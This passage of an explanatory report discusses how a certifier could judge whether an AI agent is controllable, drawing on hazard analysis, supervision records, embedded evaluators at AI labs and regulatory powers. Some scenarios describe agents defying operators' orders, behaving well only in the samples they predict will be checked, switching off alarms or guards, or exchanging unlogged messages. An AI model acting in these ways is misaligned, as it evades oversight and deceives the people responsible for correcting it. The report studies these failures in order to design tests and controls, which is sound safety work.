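In the paper's worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the chats of terrorism suspects and flag any plan for a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. The controllers are human operators, who check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the agent's flags with threats they learn of from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms that trigger a flag, or add another round of screening.

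The operators can make four mistakes in the third step. They might leave a poor agent in service, update it needlessly and cause new errors, withdraw it too late, or bring it back because they wrongly believe it is now safe.

The fourth step is the most useful to a certifier. In one scenario, the operators order the agent to flag every use of a term. The agent learns that this would swamp the staff with false alarms, so it doesn't comply. The operators notice the missing flags and force it to obey, which makes them more likely to overlook a real threat. A test that measured only obedience would count the forced compliance as a success. In another scenario, the agent can predict which chats the operators will sample and behaves well only in those. Checking more chats by the same method would not help, so the certifier should reject evidence from any sample that the agent could predict.

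For the server agent, the same four questions about the freeze command give:

- Nothing triggers a freeze, because the harm comes from an approved setting that the guard doesn't count.
- The guard freezes the agent during an urgent security update.
- The freeze comes after the fault has spread to more servers than staff can recover.
- Somebody releases the agent before finding the cause, and it repeats the mistake.

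The company then needs a limit and a test for each. For the last, it could require a second person to approve the release, and run a drill to check that the agent stays frozen without that approval.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis method guarantees finding every hazard. They studied a single control loop in operation, leaving out groups of agents and malicious insiders. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't replace trials. They suggest STPA could still be valuable when a system is impossible to control, because it might help designers recognise this and decide not to build the system. But the analyst would have to go beyond STPA's four steps and show that there is a situation in which no control action works.

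### The supervision record

Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven fields for every method of control or oversight. For the server agent's guard, it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | A program that freezes the agent and blocks copying between servers |
| Timing and type | While the agent runs; technical control |
| Risks reduced | The spread of wrong settings |
| Human involvement | Staff repair the servers and release the agent |
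| Feasibility conditions | The list of approved settings is correct, and the agent can't alter the guard |
| Failure modes | The guard breaks silently, or an approved setting does harm |
| Review plan | A weekly test with harmless markers, and a full review when permissions change |

The feasibility conditions are the most useful to the certifier because it can try to break each one. If testers find a command that lets the agent edit the list of approved settings, the record fails, even if the guard has caught every planted fault so far.

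For cases where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the guard's list covers 80% of the agent's serious mistakes, the guard detects 99% of those, and staff repair 98% of the detected ones in time. The result is

0.80 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 78%

Perfect detection would hardly improve it, but extending the list to cover 95% of mistakes would raise it to 92%.

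They also rank companies on five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, a company has not defined its risks, and they advise treating any controls it has as safety-washing. At the highest, it publishes its safeguards before any use, even internal, and prepares for risks it hasn't yet identified. The ranking could help a certifier decide how closely to check a company's own evidence. But it weights publication heavily, so a company with excellent unpublished controls would score badly.

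### Ten narrow claims

The evidence Richard and colleagues reviewed doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that they think could be supported if the methods for testing them mature. The last column applies each claim to the server agent or, for the last four, to a team of such agents.

| Claim | What it means | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
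| Bounded mission | The agent is trusted only for a defined role | It accepts a task outside that role |
| Correct path | Evaluators recognise a dangerous plan even if the result looks fine | They pass an upgrade during which the agent switched off the alarm |
| Executable constraints | A checker tests high-consequence actions against rules first | A forbidden command runs before the check |
| Discrimination | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from random variation | Nobody notices that the agent has begun to ignore a warning |
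| Diagnosis | They can find the cause and judge whether the change was justified | They can't find the note in memory that caused it |
| Correction | A correction reaches everything that relied on the error | A copy of the false note survives past the deadline |
| Composition | Testers confirm the parts' results again for the whole | The team makes more mistakes than its members' results allow for |
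| Interfaces | Testers can observe how the agents communicate | Two agents exchange messages that no log records |
| Attribution and propagation | Testers can trace a failure and measure how errors spread | They plant an error in one agent and lose track of it |
| Emergence | Testers detect new abilities or goals in the group | The team starts doing something that no test had revealed |

Executable constraints are probably the easiest to support, because a program can block a forbidden command just before it runs. Discrimination requires running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory to learn how much the agent's behaviour normally varies. For diagnosis, testers can change one item of memory at a time and keep everything else fixed. But they need to know where each item came from, and few deployed systems record this.

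Claims about groups of agents are harder to support. Richard and colleagues describe adversarial testing of assembled systems as immature and find no agreed public protocol. A company that uses a single agent can avoid the last four claims, which is a good reason to start with one. None of the ten claims shows that people can supervise the agent, so the certifier still needs the planted-fault tests of supervisors.

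Richard and colleagues also want the evidence to expire and someone to be responsible for each remaining uncertainty, which makes the decision to use a system an ongoing one. They would reassess a whole team whenever an agent joins it, and they suggest new accreditation, modelled on aviation and nuclear power, when an agent's behaviour changes. Alternatively, a certifier could approve a limited range of changes in advance.

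For the server agent, reasonable expiry conditions might be:

- the stop drill expires when the agent gains a tool
- the supervisors' results expire after six months, or sooner if one of them leaves
- the measured rate of spread expires when the network changes
- the clean trials expire when the developer replaces the model.

If nobody renews an expired item, the verdict goes back to "not shown controllable" and the company's fallback script takes over the essential jobs.

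### Who gets to look

A certifier who sees only the file has to trust the company that wrote it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also learn too little if they test only the final version of a model shortly before release. Some of the most severe risks can arise earlier, when the developer uses the model internally. Others depend on the monitors and procedures around the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

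One such arrangement began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

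The terms were broader for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material could help other developers advance faster. He accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access would be enough for a certifier, because it has to check the evidence but doesn't have to publish it.

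Evaluators with this kind of access don't always agree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced four outside assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings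 of models in training.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the limits on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

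OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Many AI safety researchers consider the new programme far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to.

These assessors examine developers, so a company that gives a purchased model control of its servers could go unexamined. They also publish findings rather than grant permission, so the developer still decides whether to release a model. A certifier with the power to grant permission should treat evidence it hasn't seen as if it didn't exist. For an agent with narrow permissions, the certifier may not need much from the developer, because the deploying company can supply the configuration, the guard and the network logs.

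### The order of questions

With the file and the access to check it, the certifier can ask four questions in order:

1. Does the file define the deployment, its conditions of use and the acceptable outcomes? If not, the certifier returns it.
2. Do those conditions include a situation in which no available intervention keeps the outcome acceptable? If so, the verdict is "shown uncontrollable" and the certifier refuses.
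3. Does current evidence show that the limits hold, that correction arrives in time even on the slowest shift, and that failures stay below the agreed rate? If so, the verdict is "shown controllable within stated limits", and the certificate states those limits and the expiry conditions.
4. If the verdict is "not shown controllable", how much harm could the deployment do?

Checking for a hopeless situation before running trials saves effort. Otherwise, a company could spend three years completing 550,000 clean tasks before the certifier finds a permission in the configuration that makes the deployment uncontrollable.

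The developer or deployer bears the burden of proving control, but a certifier that returns "shown uncontrollable" should have to prove that verdict too.

"Not shown controllable" should block release if the possible harm is irreversible, would fall on people who haven't agreed to bear it, or exceeds what the company could pay for. In other cases, the certifier could allow a trial in which even complete failure would be tolerable. The server agent's first stage, on 20 servers, qualifies if the agent can't reach customers' data.

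### The cost of each mistake

A certifier can approve a deployment that is uncontrollable or refuse one that is controllable. Let q be the probability that the deployment is uncontrollable, given the evidence so far. Let H be the harm from approving it if it is, and B the benefit lost by refusing it if it isn't. Then

expected loss from approving = qH

expected loss from refusing = (1 − q)B

and approval has the lower expected loss if

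q < B/(B + H)

Suppose the server agent would save the company $200,000 a year, and the certifier puts q at 10%. If the worst outcome is an outage costing $300,000, approval is better for any q below 40%. If the worst outcome is a customer data leak costing $5 million, approval is better only if q is below 3.8%.

The certifier could also wait three months for more tests. If the tests settled whether the agent is controllable, the only loss would be three months' benefit in the 90% of cases where it is.

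| Decision at q = 10% | Worst case is an outage | Worst case is a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse for a year | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Test for three months, then decide | $45,000 | $45,000 |

The doubt is the same in both columns, but the certifier should approve the first deployment now and test the second. Real tests would not settle the question completely, so waiting is somewhat less attractive than it looks here.

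The calculation depends on q, which nobody can measure for a new kind of system. One expert might say 1% and another 20%. The calculation also counts a dollar lost by a customer the same as a dollar saved by the company, although the customer had no say in the decision. For catastrophic harm, the threshold is too low for expert opinion to be useful. If H were 10,000 times B, approval would require q to be below about 0.01%. An expert who was 99% sure that the system was controllable would still put q at 1%, about 100 times too high. Only a restriction that rules out the harm could then justify approval.

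### Would this bar useful systems?

Some would object that demanding proof keeps out systems that do more good than harm. The X-29 could not have flown if officials had insisted on the usual safety margin. Nobody has shown that the company's human administrators are controllable either, and they will keep installing wrong settings if the certifier refuses the agent. Refusal can also leave security holes open longer.

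The objection is right that a certifier should consider what would happen without the agent. If staff working by hand cause two uncontained faults a year, an agent that causes one is an improvement. For the server agent, though, refusal is less harmful than it sounds, because it applies only to one set of permissions. The company can remove the permission that led to the refusal and apply again.

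This is much harder for an agent that is useful because its permissions are broad. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers can't cut it off from the outside world. A strict certifier will sometimes refuse such an agent even though it would have done no harm, and the public would have to decide whether to accept such refusals.

### The verdict on the server agent

Suppose the company allows at most one uncontained fault a year and no leak of customers' data, and the agent makes one serious fault a month. In the deployment as first described, staff would notice about 36% of faults too late, leaving more than four uncontained a year. Under the more generous model, which accounts for there being only 200 servers, staff have another 33 seconds but would still be too late for about 18% of faults, or roughly two a year.

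Once a fault passes the recovery limit, staff could still switch off all 200 servers, but the company accepts an outage on only a few. The available interventions therefore fail too often under either model, so the verdict is "shown uncontrollable" and the company has to change the deployment.

The company adds the guard that freezes the agent and blocks copying. It also limits each command to one server, protects the last usable backup of each server, blocks outside connections and resets the agent's memory every night. The certifier can no longer find a hopeless situation, but nobody has tested the new arrangement, so the verdict is "not shown controllable". The company then runs 6,700 tasks without a serious mistake and plants 368 varied faults, all of which the guard catches. The stop drill leaves nothing running, and the model can't distinguish the trial transcripts from real ones. The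 certifier can now approve the agent within its stated limits.

| Deployment | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | Shown uncontrollable | Staff would fail to contain two to four faults a year |
| With the guard and restrictions, untested | Not shown controllable | The trials have not taken place |
| With the guard and restrictions, tested | Shown controllable within stated limits | The agent and the guard both passed |
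| The same, but it can read customers' data and open outside connections | Shown uncontrollable | Data can leave in seconds, and no command retrieves it |
| The same as the approved version, but it can run its own scripts on every server | Not shown controllable | A script might disable the guard |

An agent that can read customers' data loses its approval if it is also allowed to open outside connections, because it could then leak the data. The guard wouldn't catch a leak, since it counts wrong settings and a leak doesn't change any. The certifier can withdraw the certificate without new trials, even though the model, staff and guard are the same and every test result is still accurate.

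That conclusion depends on the company's refusal to accept any leak. If it accepted one leak in ten years, the agent's own behaviour would matter, and the verdict would be "not shown controllable". To show that the agent hardly ever sends data out, the company would need about 5.5 million tasks without a leak.

### Existing powers to refuse

Nuclear law comes closest to the rule that the applicant must prove its case. An American reactor can't operate without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In January 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's application because the application lacked information about possible accidents and the classification of safety systems. The NRC had not found the design dangerous, and Oklo was free to apply again, so the decision was much like "not shown controllable". In May 2025 a presidential order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.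 Such a deadline is safe only if the regulator still refuses an application that is incomplete when the time runs out.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The Protocol forbids attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target, or whose effects can't be limited as the Protocol requires. A state that found an autonomous weapon uncontrollable in this sense could not lawfully use it. But each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. The United States has not joined the Protocol, although its policy requires legal reviews of weapons. It is unclear whether Article 36 covers an agent that only advises commanders.

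General-purpose AI models need no such permission to go on the market. Developers who sign the EU Code of Practice commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its systemic risks, including loss of control, to be acceptable, so they act as their own certifiers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market.

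Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reports that a US executive order asks developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill contains the core of an earlier 269-page draft on overseeing advanced AI. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Institute for Law & AI calls for legislation because the existing powers are legally questionable, were not designed for such systems and give the affected company no due process.

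Two international documents support judging a system before its use, but neither gives anyone the power to block a system. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, the fourth of which is "validated deployment". An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Failure to show that a system is controllable would therefore be sufficient grounds for banning its development, not just its release, but the statement doesn't specify what evidence would establish control.

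AI companies have also made proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's June proposal for government testing modelled on aviation. A certifier would need to know how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing, and the institute criticises OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, for covering these in far less detail than how federal law would override state law.

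At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. White describes the essay as five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The limit would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. No authority can yet enforce these proposals.

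David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. He meant that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for instance by supporting rules only large companies can afford to meet. The concern is reasonable, because a company that helps write the test may gain when its rivals fail. But it doesn't show that testing is unnecessary, and Congress could reduce the problem by keeping the certifier independent of developers and matching its demands to each agent's permissions. A small company whose agent can only read server settings would then need to show little more than its configuration and a working network block.
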